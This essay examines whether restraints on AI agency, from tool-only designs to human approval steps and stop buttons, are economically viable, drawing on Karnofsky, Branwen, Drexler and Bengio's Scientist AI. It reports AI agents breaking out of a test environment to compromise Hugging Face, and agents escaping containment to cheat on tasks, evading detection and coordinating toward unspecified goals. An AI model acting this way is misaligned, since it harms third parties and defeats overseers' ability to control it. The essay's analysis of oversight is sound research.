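# Which observations would settle whether limits on AI agency are economically viable

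## Tools, agents and what it means to restrain agency

Writers on AI safety sort AI systems by who acts on the result. A tool returns information or a proposal and leaves the action to someone or something else. An agent pursues a goal over several steps and carries out the actions itself. Google Maps is a tool because it plans a route and leaves the driving to someone else, whereas a driverless taxi is an agent because it also drives the passenger there. Some researchers propose keeping the most capable AI systems as tools, or close to tools, because a system that cannot act alone has fewer ways to do harm. Critics reply that users will abandon such systems as soon as agents can do the same work. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people would keep using tools once agents were available.

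Road travel already has an agent, the robotaxi, as well as a tool, the route planner. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to data from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But people in those cities still use route planners, and Waymo bears the cost of driving nearly half its miles without a passenger. Even this unusually clear comparison therefore leaves the question open until someone specifies which users, which trips and what price.

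### Karnofsky's definition

The usual definition of tools and agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a charity evaluator's assessment of a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. It describes both as programs with two steps. In step 1, both use a data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. In step 2, the tool displays A, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions, while the agent executes A.

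Karnofsky had earlier written this out as a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome against what the user asked for, and keeps the best action. The last line reports that action, and replacing it with a line that executes the action would make the program an agent.

He concluded from this that a tool has no reason to trick its user. He also concluded that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which he thought was possible in nearly all existing software. The economic dispute depends only on this second, practical claim.

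Karnofsky's earliest dated statement of the tool AI idea is from May 2011, and his full definition came a year later, but accounts of the origin differ. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, credits the term to the critique of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky posted in May 2012. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to 2011 but dates the critique to 2013, a year late. The original record is a telephone transcript and a series of emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky told Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could report them rather than act on them. The Google Maps comparison followed by email on 15 May and the code on 18 May. Karnofsky did not present the idea as new even then, since he said on the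 call that some people called such a system "Oracle AI".

In the 15 May email, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless the owner managed to connect the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Connecting them was certainly not easy, but the claim about temptation has aged badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, judged the temptation better. He observed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that AI programmers were generally keener to make self-driving cars possible than to "just" do Google Maps.

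### A ladder of restraints

Karnofsky's definition clearly separates tools from agents when a program picks a single action. Present-day agents repeatedly act, read the result and choose the next action. A person could intervene at each step, so agency comes in degrees. Karnofsky allowed for this, suggesting that if a tool needed more data, its developers could begin by reviewing every proposal to collect some, then drop particular reviews once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. Tallinn relayed a coarser scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

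Agency restraint means any deliberate limit on what a system may decide or do by itself. The table lists six such limits, roughly in order of how much they leave to people, and shows how each applies to the same job. An online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the job is to find the fault, correct the code and deploy the fix.

| Restraint | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
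| No goals in training | Estimates how probable each explanation of the fault is | Chooses an explanation, writes the correction, tests it and releases it |
| Answers only | Writes out corrected code on request | Copies the code in, runs the tests, reports errors back, releases it |
| Human approval of each action | Proposes to open a file, change a line, run a test, and waits each time | Says yes or no to every proposal |
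| Human approval of the plan | Drafts a plan, then carries it out | Reads and amends the plan, agrees once, and decides again if the plan has to change |
| Automatic checks on actions | Works freely inside fixed limits | Writes the limits beforehand (no access to customer records, no release unless all tests pass) and reads the log afterwards |
| A human who can only stop the system | Does the whole job | Assigns the job, watches or does not watch, and can halt it |

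The top rung, goal-free training, concerns how developers train the model, while the lower rungs concern what they let it do afterwards. Goal-free training is the idea behind the Scientist AI proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. A developer could combine such training with any of the lower rungs, for instance by placing the model inside ordinary code that passes its outputs on as actions.

In the middle of the ladder, the main variable is the number of approval steps, where a person must agree to a proposed action before the system takes it. Suppose the repair takes 40 actions and each approval takes half a minute. Approving every action then takes 20 minutes of a person's time, while approving a plan might take five. Automatic checks take none during the job, though somebody spent time writing them. These figures are illustrative and leave out waiting. If the person has gone to lunch,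 the system on the third rung stands idle until they return.

The rungs are ordered by human involvement, and a higher rung is not necessarily safer. A strict automatic check may block a mistake that a tired reviewer would approve. The official rung also does not always match what happens in practice. A reviewer who clicks yes 40 times without reading is on the third rung on paper but close to the bottom one in practice, so anyone studying restraint has to record what reviewers do as well as what the product's settings require.

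The bottom rung, the power to stop a system, looks like the cheapest to keep because it costs almost nothing until someone uses it, but it is doubtful how much it restrains. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. Because the sample consists of cases that went wrong, it probably includes few systems that somebody halted in time, so the 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons. It does suggest that a power to stop is worth little unless somebody holds it, is watching and has a mechanism that works.

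Perez also describes a case in which someone other than the operator stopped the system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face staff noticed the break-in and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not work out that the intruders were its own agents until four days later.

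### Three questions about viability

The loss from restraint is the output, quality or money that people give up by using the restrained version of a system instead of the unrestrained one, other things equal. A restraint is economically viable if developers and users keep it, either because that loss is small enough or because a lasting rule makes all competitors bear it. People in this debate often treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone can build a capable restrained system, whether it matches an agent in quality and price, and whether people will leave it restrained.

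In 2012, Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. By about 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he had come to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. Chat assistants have since shown that developers can build very capable systems and offer them in a form that only gives answers. But developers commonly use reinforcement learning to make those assistants, so their success doesn't settle whether goal-free training is feasible.

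Yudkowsky raised a further difficulty with building a tool, which is that it has to explain its proposal well enough for a person to judge it. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. A person still has to approve the proposal, but is taking the prediction on faith.

Yudkowsky treated human advice as one more input to be weighed, and thought its drawbacks usually outweighed its benefits. His examples were computers that reallocate memory and cars that apply stability control without human approval, and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. Branwen goes further and expects agents to reason better than tools as well as act better. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that people drop approval where it adds little, but weaker evidence about decisions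 such as releasing new payment code, where a mistake is expensive and a few minutes' delay does little harm.

Tallinn had already suggested that if there were several rival systems, the groups running them would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to have won already. That answer depends on one group suddenly getting far ahead. When several companies sell comparable systems, Tallinn's point applies in full.

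Whether people will leave a system restrained depends on their habits. A systems administrator described one such habit in a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The commenter would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The commenter called this move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". Later writers would call part of this wrapping, which means adding code around a tool to make it part of an agent. But the commenter could not imagine an administrator wanting a program that improved itself, and would run any such improvements personally, one at a time.

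This is one person's account of one trade, but it describes the same trigger, proven reliability, that Karnofsky proposed for dropping human reviews. Karnofsky, who defended tools, and the practitioner, who turned them into agents, both expected people to remove approval steps that had stopped catching errors. Neither settles how far this process would go, or whether it would stop sooner where errors are more serious.

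Answering yes to one of the three questions does not imply a yes to the others. A company might build a programming assistant that only answers questions and matches an agent on every job its customers have, but the customers might still connect it to their servers because copying code is tedious. A restrained system might also be clearly slower than an agent and keep its users for decades because the law requires a human signature.

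Karnofsky and Tallinn's correspondence is an example of treating these questions as one. After six weeks, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that all three of these would hold: the first human-level AI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but perhaps close enough. Tallinn put the same scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky thought their differences had more to do with philosophy and with how people would use such an AI than with computer science. They ended without agreeing on an observation that would change either of their minds.

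### Can anyone measure "tool-like"?

Some critics think no observation can yet settle whether limits on AI agency are economically viable, because nobody has defined "tool-like" well enough to measure it. In their view, the boundary between tools and agents resembles the one between living and non-living matter, where everyone can classify the easy cases but nobody has a theory for classifying the hard ones. Whether something counts as a tool also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, since a calculator is plainly a tool but can be part of a machine that pursues a goal. Yudkowsky wrote that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody specifies how the program models its user, predicts consequences, searches for plans and explains them.

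A test of the economic question needs only a specified level of autonomy and a specified task. For example, one group of programmers could use a model to fix a set of faults in a shop's payment code, approving each of its actions, while a second group uses the same model on the same faults with only the power to stop it. The experimenters would then compare the time taken, the money spent and the faults that remain. They would not have to decide whether the model wants anything. An observer can check whether there was an approval step and whether the programmers used it, and the experimenters define the boundary of the system when they specify the level of autonomy.

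The reply works for the five lower rungs, which describe what a system is permitted to do, but less well for goal-free training, which is meant to shape the inside of the model. An experimenter can name the training procedure but cannot yet confirm that the resulting model has no goals, so the critics' objection mostly still holds there. A result for payment code also may not hold for medical advice. And this kind of test measures the cost of a restraint, not how much safety it adds.

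Safety strategies still depend on the answers. If people will keep approval steps voluntarily, it makes sense to spend money on better review, such as clearer explanations, reviewers with time to read them, and checks that they do. If only a shared rule will keep the steps in place, the priority becomes legislation and enforcement, and a laboratory that restrains only its own products may lose customers to one that does not. If even rules fail, safety would depend on making agents themselves trustworthy and on being able to stop them. Karnofsky's advice to donors followed this logic. In 2012 the prospect of safe tools was one of his main reasons for advising against gifts to the Singularity Institute, whose research assumed agents. By 2016 he was calling the risks of advanced AI an outstanding cause for philanthropy, partly because he had less confidence in tools, though that was not the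 main reason.

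## What each side predicts about the cost of restraint

Like Karnofsky and Tallinn, later writers on both sides have argued mostly from principle, but their arguments imply testable predictions. If agents outperform tools, the advantage must appear in something measurable, such as the time a job takes or the accuracy of a forecast. If restrained systems can compete, there should be fields where people keep an approval step they are free to drop.

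The fullest case against restraint is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where Branwen makes two claims. Agents will act better than tools, because people are slow. They will also think better, because choosing which data to collect, how long to compute and which experiment to run is itself a kind of action. The claims need separate tests, because either one could make a given restraint uneconomic even if the other does not.

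### The cost of a slow human step

The claim about action rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a growing share of the total time and eventually limit how fast the whole process can run. Branwen applies this to human approval. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

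The same reasoning gives a formula for what an approval step costs. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, of which approval takes a share h and the AI's own work takes the remaining 1 − h. The AI's work then becomes k times faster, while the person stays the same. With approval, the job now takes h + (1 − h)/k. Without approval it takes (1 − h)/k. Dividing the first by the second shows how many times faster the job becomes when the person leaves:

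1 + hk/(1 − h)

If approval takes a tenth of the time at the start (h = 0.1), removing it makes the job 1.11 times faster at k = 1, 2.11 times faster at k = 10 and 12.1 times faster at k = 100. Approval takes the same amount of time in each case, but its share of the job grows from a tenth to nearly all of it. So restraint should slow work down more, at least in relative terms, as AI systems become more capable.

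The formula assumes that the AI waits for each approval, that the amount of reviewing stays fixed, and that nothing else in the job is slow. People can change the first two. In the example of the payment fault at the online shop, a person spent half a minute approving each of 40 actions. Assuming the AI's own work takes three hours, the table shows the job's total time under four ways of arranging the review, as a multiple of the time it would take with no review. The figures are illustrative.

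| AI's own work | Approve each action (20 min) | Approve eight batches of five actions (8 min) | Approve the plan once (5 min) | Review each action while the AI carries on (20 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes (k = 1) | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 18 minutes (k = 10) | 2.11 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 1.8 minutes (k = 100) | 12.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 11.1 |

Batching and plan approval greatly reduce the loss but do not stop it growing. Parallel review adds no time while the AI is slower than the reviewer. Once the AI is faster, the job has to wait for the reviewer to finish. This adds only two minutes at k = 10, but at k = 100 the delay is almost as long as with ordinary approval. Parallel review also works only if someone can undo what the AI did while waiting for the reviewer's decision, which is possible for a draft code change but not for a refund to a customer's bank.

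A ratio of 12 may also matter less than it appears to. At k = 100, the shop with a reviewer fixes its fault in about 22 minutes, down from 200, while its rival without a reviewer takes two. A trading firm would lose its business over such a gap, but a shop probably would not notice it on a single repair. The reviewer still spends 20 minutes on each job, but the total can become expensive because people request more repairs when repairs are cheap and fast. At 1,000 jobs a day, approving every action would take about 42 full-time reviewers, and approving plans would take about ten. A test of Branwen's claim should therefore measure the money spent on reviewers as well as the delay they cause.

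The remaining assumption, that nothing else is slow, fails in much of science. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose that laboratory tests take 70% of a project's time, the AI's analysis 20% and human approval 10%. Even if the analysis became instantaneous, removing the approval step would make the project only 1.14 times as fast. In such a field, the cost of restraint is limited unless laboratory tests become faster.

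Branwen's claim about action thus predicts that, in fields where the AI does most of the work and nothing else delays it, the ratio will rise with each faster generation of models, even after people have organized their reviewing as efficiently as they can. If models became ten times faster and the ratio stayed flat, it would follow arithmetically that people had found a way to review much less. An observer would then want to check whether they were also missing more errors.

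### Why agents might think better

Branwen considers the claim about inference the more important of the two. Learning involves many choices, and a system that makes them well learns more from less data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a material fails. Testing at random temperatures would take about 1,000 tests. If the system always tests halfway between the highest temperature the material has survived and the lowest at which it has failed, ten tests are enough. Branwen cites formal results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error rate ε falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

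Larger systems provide other examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. YouTube used a recommendation system that predicted the next video a user would watch. It replaced that system with one that learned by reinforcement from the effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

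These examples are much stronger evidence against some restraints than against others. Many of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside the computation or during training and have no outside effects. Attention, which lets a language model weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, counts as action in this sense, and every chat assistant that only answers questions uses it. Approval steps don't affect these choices. They interfere with inference only when the system has to ask permission to look something up or run a test, and a company can approve a whole class of harmless lookups in advance.

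The claim does threaten one restraint, goal-free training, which forbids a system to learn from the effects of its outputs. YouTube is a better guide here than AlphaGo, which is a weak one because a Go program can play millions of games against itself without affecting anyone. According to the lead researcher, YouTube's gain came from leading users toward a different state instead of recommending content they already knew. This was a commercial success, but it is also roughly what worries people about systems that learn from their effects on users.

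In a fair test, experimenters would train two systems on the same data with the same amount of computation, one only to predict and the other also to obtain good outcomes. They would then compare the systems' forecasts of events that neither can influence. Branwen expects the agent to win in the long run, probably by a margin that widens as data sets and computers grow, but grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. A win for the pure predictor at small scale would therefore prove little, but it would be strong evidence against Branwen's prediction if the agent's lead kept shrinking as the systems grew.

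Branwen also remarks on how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model that learned only by predicting text, could imitate agents. This is evidence both against and for the essay's main argument, since prediction alone produced a more capable system than one would expect from that argument, but others could easily turn that system into an agent.

### The proof that an agent can always imitate a tool

Branwen offers a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool, so its options include all those open to a tool. Its best option is therefore at least as good as the tool's, and better whenever acting helps.

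The mathematics is sound, but it compares the best possible behaviour of each system, whereas a customer gets whatever behaviour the training produced. Branwen partly allows for this by noting that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back and must operate long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. The larger omission is the cost of giving a system the power to act, whether or not it uses that power. A shop that lets an AI system release payment code has to monitor it, insure against its mistakes and answer to customers for them. An agent that behaves exactly like a tool still imposes those costs, because nobody knows in advance that it will behave that way.

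Adding these costs turns the proof into a comparison that can go either way. Let g be the value of the approval time saved on each job, s the extra spending on monitoring and insurance, p the increase in the chance of a serious error when nobody approves, and L the loss from such an error, including any liability. Removing approval pays only if

g > s + pL

In the payment example, approval takes 20 minutes, which costs $20 if the reviewer earns $60 an hour. If s is zero and a bad release would cost the shop $50,000, the shop should keep the reviewer as long as the reviewer stops at least one such release in 2,500 jobs. If a bad release costs only $500, the reviewer has to stop at least one in 25 jobs. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might let the same model run freely in one department and require approval in another.

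Better models make fewer errors, so p should fall over time and the comparison should shift toward agents. But companies also give better models bigger jobs, which raises L. Also, p can be negative when the reviewer does more harm than good. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but from around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human mistakes, even misclicks. In fields that have reached this stage, approval lowers quality as well as taking time, and only a legal or moral reason to have a person decide can justify it.

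Trading illustrates the other danger. Branwen cites Knight Capital, whose trading software ran up heavy losses before people could work out what was wrong, as evidence that firms cannot keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. The case is equally good evidence that L, which the proof does not include, can be very large.

Estimating p is also hard. A company can count past bugs, but ordinary bugs are no longer the only concern. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Companies have few records for estimating how often agents will do such things, and insurers have few for setting premiums.

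Branwen concedes, outside the proof, that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. The claim can't be falsified as stated, because if people were still using tools rather than agents after 20 years, one could always suppose that they had resisted the pressure. It would become testable if someone specified a field, a date and a share of users.

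### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed economic case on the other side. He starts from the services people pay for, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, none of which needs every ability. Developers can build each service from components they test separately, and can automate the development of new services in the same way. In his view, a general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals would add nothing customers want, and would be harder to build and control.

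Drexler's services include agents such as self-driving cars, so he is not defending tools in the strict sense. He wants to limit the scope of a system's goal, but is content to let the system act quickly and alone within a bounded task. His disagreement with Branwen is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both use high-speed trading as an example and expect people to hand such decisions to machines.

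The two sides disagree about slower decisions. Drexler separates tactical choices, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade, from strategic ones, such as deciding what a war or a company is for. Speed matters less in strategy, the stakes are higher, and people often disagree about what counts as success. A system that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could pick one. The chosen strategy can include instant responses. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades and which provides for immediate retaliation. In terms of the speed formula, he keeps the approval step but moves it to a point where it doesn't delay anything.

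Drexler treats research on AI in a similar way. People can participate in the research, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it for signs of danger. Only participation slows the work down, so basic research could run at full speed while people guide and monitor from outside. This removes most of the delay, but people no longer approve individual steps. Such oversight sits near the bottom of the ladder of restraints, among automatic checks and the power to stop. Drexler's argument that oversight adds little delay is about this looser kind.

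His most original point is that some of the time spent on review is part of the product. An engineer designing a building has to find out what the client wants, and the client often works that out by rejecting proposals. An agent that skipped this process would finish sooner but deliver the wrong building. He also counts oversight as part of the task in biomedical research, where law and institutional rules often require it. If he is right, a study that counts all human involvement as a loss will overstate the cost of restraint.

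It is less clear that customers will want to keep control. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, argues that a tool that is good at drawing up plans would often recommend that its owner turn it into an agent, because the best plan uses the owner's resources most effectively and the AI itself may be the most effective of them. A commenter objected that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. That objection is fair for narrow tools but weaker for a system that people ask how to run a business.

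As a partial answer, Drexler proposes that developers train advisers to find the plan that would have the best results if the client accepted it, and give them no credit for getting it accepted, so that they gain nothing by manipulating the client. Such an adviser would not oversell a plan that gave it more autonomy, but it would still rank that plan first whenever it was the best. Drexler also warns that developers who compete on popularity may sell advice that appeals to clients but harms them.

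His forecast is therefore more qualified than his slogan that general agents "offer no compelling value". He thought people would probably build them anyway unless someone stopped them, partly because so many want to, and he worried about agents with the open-ended goal of making money. LawZero, the organisation behind Scientist AI, describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. That counts against his view that commercial incentives for general agents are weak, though customers may still use such agents mainly for bounded jobs. His claim about strategy remains open, but it would be false if boards and ministries that already had excellent AI advice routinely and voluntarily let AI make the final choice too.

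### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a design that allows action but is meant to ensure that the intelligent component has no goals of its own. LawZero is developing this design. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

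That component, the predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might return 0.05. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would assign given all the training data. For harder questions, a second component, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof. The predictor then estimates the probability of each and combines them into its answer.

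Scientist AI's training data need special preparation. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may also learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. Before training, Scientist AI's developers would label measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and everything else as a statement made by a particular person. "Red is the best colour" would be recorded as something a person said, and the predictor's task would be to explain why they might have said it, without treating the opinion as true.

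Training must also be what the designers call consequence-invariant, meaning that no reward or penalty may depend on what happens in the world because of the predictor's answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also wants to forecast Brazil's results. He can guarantee a correct forecast by predicting defeat and deliberately losing the game. If a predictor's training score depends only on a fixed set of past data, influencing events in this way can't improve the score. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks, because that is just another question about the world.

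Any agency the system needs goes into the scaffold, ordinary code that calls the predictor, uses other tools and controls what is released. People can read this code and audit its rules. Under one rule, the guardrail, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases an answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if the difference, measured in log-odds, reaches a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% with no answer, revealing the figure would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, about 42-fold, or 3.7 in log-odds, and the scaffold would return no prediction.

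Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would add more than an agreed amount of risk even behind the guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors that fit the data about equally well, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the strength of the result depends on those arguments. The bound does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

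Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a non-agentic system would lose to its commercial rivals because a competitive system has to run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes. They reply that this confuses the scaffold, which acts, with the predictor, which must stay honest. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations and call other programs, then pass the results to the predictor as evidence. A learned component may even choose which tool to call, as long as it is judged by how much it improves the accuracy of the prediction and not by its effect on the world.

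This answers part of Branwen's claim about inference. A system built this way could choose its tests as cleverly as the one looking for the failure temperature, but it may not learn from its effects on the world while running. Developers can use later observations only as ordinary records in a new training run, and they may not choose among versions by how well each did after release. That rules out the method behind YouTube's improvement, along with the common practice of releasing two versions and keeping the one customers prefer. A rival free to use both methods would have an advantage of unknown size.

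The design also requires someone to sort the training data, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't give a finished method. The guardrail needs two extra estimates for every answer, and each withheld answer may disappoint a paying customer. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which suits a forecasting service better than an ambulance dispatcher. But the guardrail is automatic, so the formula for slow human approval hardly applies to it.

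The reply therefore shows that a restrained system could gather information and use tools, but not that it would match an agent in quality or price. Bengio and colleagues state that designing a Scientist AI agent, with tool use or full agentic abilities, is beyond the scope of their paper. Its cost of restraint will be unknown until someone builds one and compares it with a conventional agent on the same work.

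### Four hypotheses and what each forbids

These positions reduce to four hypotheses about the economics of restraint. To make them testable, the table defines a restraint as "cheap" if it reduces the output, quality or money at stake by less than a tenth. The figure is arbitrary, but the two sides have to agree on one before they look at results.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | An observation it forbids |
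|---|---|---|
| Restraint is cheap everywhere | Every field has some workable form of human approval that costs less than a tenth | A field in which even the best-arranged approval, such as agreeing to a plan once, costs half the output |
| Restraint is cheap in some fields | People keep approval voluntarily where errors are expensive or other steps are slow, and drop it elsewhere | With no rule in either field, people drop approval as fast where errors are expensive as where they are trivial |
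| Restraint is affordable only under a shared rule | Without a rule, firms that drop restraint take customers from firms that keep it, but a rule that binds them all will last | With no rule, restrained firms keep their customers for years against unrestrained rivals selling the same service |
| Restraint is not stable even under a rule | Firms and users get round any rule, for instance by adding a scaffold or approving without reading | Years into an enforced rule, with agents much cheaper, reviewers still read proposals and reject bad ones |

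Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy puts him closest to the second hypothesis. Branwen falls between the last two, because he concedes that law might stop the adoption of agents but calls the use of tools a highly unstable equilibrium. Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a hypothesis. Scientist AI could spread without a rule if goal-free training cost little, but would need one if it cost a lot.

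High-speed trading already rules out the version of the first hypothesis in which a person approves every action, since Branwen and Drexler both accept that no trading firm could work that way. The hypothesis can still be true only if approving a strategy in advance counts as restraint. Anyone who claims that restraint costs little therefore has to say which rung of the ladder they mean before anyone measures its cost. Otherwise they could respond to each bad result by moving down a rung, until the only restraint left was a stop button with nobody watching it.

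Most real observations will only shift the odds between two hypotheses, as measured by a likelihood ratio, without producing a result that the table forbids. The second and third hypotheses are the hardest to separate because costly errors and strict rules tend to occur in the same fields. A hospital might keep its approval steps to protect patients or to obey the law, and it would look the same either way. The most informative fields are those where errors are costly and no law requires a human decision.

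## Telling decisive observations from ambiguous ones

Critics of limits on AI agency cite the sales of coding agents, and defenders cite the agent projects that companies have abandoned. The strength of either as evidence depends on how probable it would be if such limits were economically viable, compared with how probable it would be if they were not. If the two probabilities are close, the observation is weak evidence, however striking it looks.

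### Weighing one observation

Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio. To use it, turn the current probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 90% becomes 9. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The examples below use invented probabilities, start from even odds and merge the four hypotheses into two. The first is that restraint is viable without a shared rule because it costs little, either in every field or in some. The second covers the cases where restraint needs a shared rule or fails even under one.

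Suppose the best-selling coding products are agents. I would put the probability of this at 0.95 if restraint is not viable without a rule, and at 0.8 if it is. The second number is high because programmers can test code and undo changes, so even someone who believes restraint is viable would expect them to stop requiring approval early. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, which raises the probability that restraint is not viable without a rule from 50% to 54%.

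Suppose experimenters run a matched trial in several fields, with the same model doing the same work with and without approval steps, and find that approval costs less than a tenth in each. The probability of this result might be 0.6 if restraint is viable without a rule and 0.05 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio would then be 12, which would raise the probability that restraint is viable without a rule from 50% to 92%.

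The 0.6 is an average over two hypotheses. Someone might give the result a probability of 0.9 if restraint is cheap everywhere and 0.5 if it is cheap only in some fields, and consider the second hypothesis three times as likely as the first. A person who reversed those weights would get 0.8 and a ratio of 16. So two people can agree on what each hypothesis predicts and still disagree somewhat about the strength of the evidence. This is a reason to return to the four separate hypotheses when a result is close.

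The statistician I. J. Good gave this method its usual vocabulary. His *Weight of Evidence* (1985) defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds, so people can add up the weights of separate pieces of evidence. Alan Turing's unit was the deciban, ten times the logarithm to base 10. Good thought that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest difference that human judgment can perceive. The matched trial weighs 10.8 decibans. The sales of coding agents weigh 0.7, less than Good thought anyone could notice, and it would take about 15 independent facts of that weight to equal the trial.

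Good thought that jurors could judge the ratio of such probabilities more easily than either probability alone, since both are often tiny. He suggested that they split the evidence into pieces, judge each piece, and check whether their answer changed when they imagined hearing the pieces in another order. Someone who read first about abandoned agent projects and then about record sales of agents could likewise imagine having read them in reverse.

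The threshold for a decisive ratio is a matter of convention. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes a scale by Harold Jeffreys on which only ratios above 100 are decisive. On the paper's own scale, a ratio between 1 and 3 is worth no more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 is positive evidence and 20 to 150 is strong. Here an observation is ambiguous if its ratio lies between 1/3 and 3. It is decisive if the ratio is at least 10, or at most 1/10, and both sides accepted that figure beforehand. This threshold is lower than Jeffreys's because people have to choose safety strategies long before they are 99% sure.

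A decisive observation in this sense will not change everyone's mind. Someone who is 99% confident has odds of 99 to 1, so an observation with a tenfold likelihood ratio against their view leaves them 91% confident. They need two such observations to reach about even odds. Tallinn attributed about that much confidence to Karnofsky in 2011, so one good experiment would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

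### Five facts with one cause

Five independent facts, each as weak as the sales of coding agents, would together raise the probability from 50% to 70%, because 1.19 to the fifth power is about 2.4. But sales, product launches, investment, job advertisements and adoption surveys may all reflect the same enthusiasm for agents. If they do, the other four are nearly certain on either hypothesis once the sales are known. If each of the four then has a probability of 0.99 on one hypothesis and 0.98 on the other, together they raise the probability only from 54%, its level after the sales alone, to 55%.

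Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the rule that the weight of a second item of evidence has to be judged given the first, so an item used twice adds nothing the second time. Good's example is a juror who holds it against the accused that he is in the dock. The evidence that put him there will come up during the trial, so the juror would be counting it twice.

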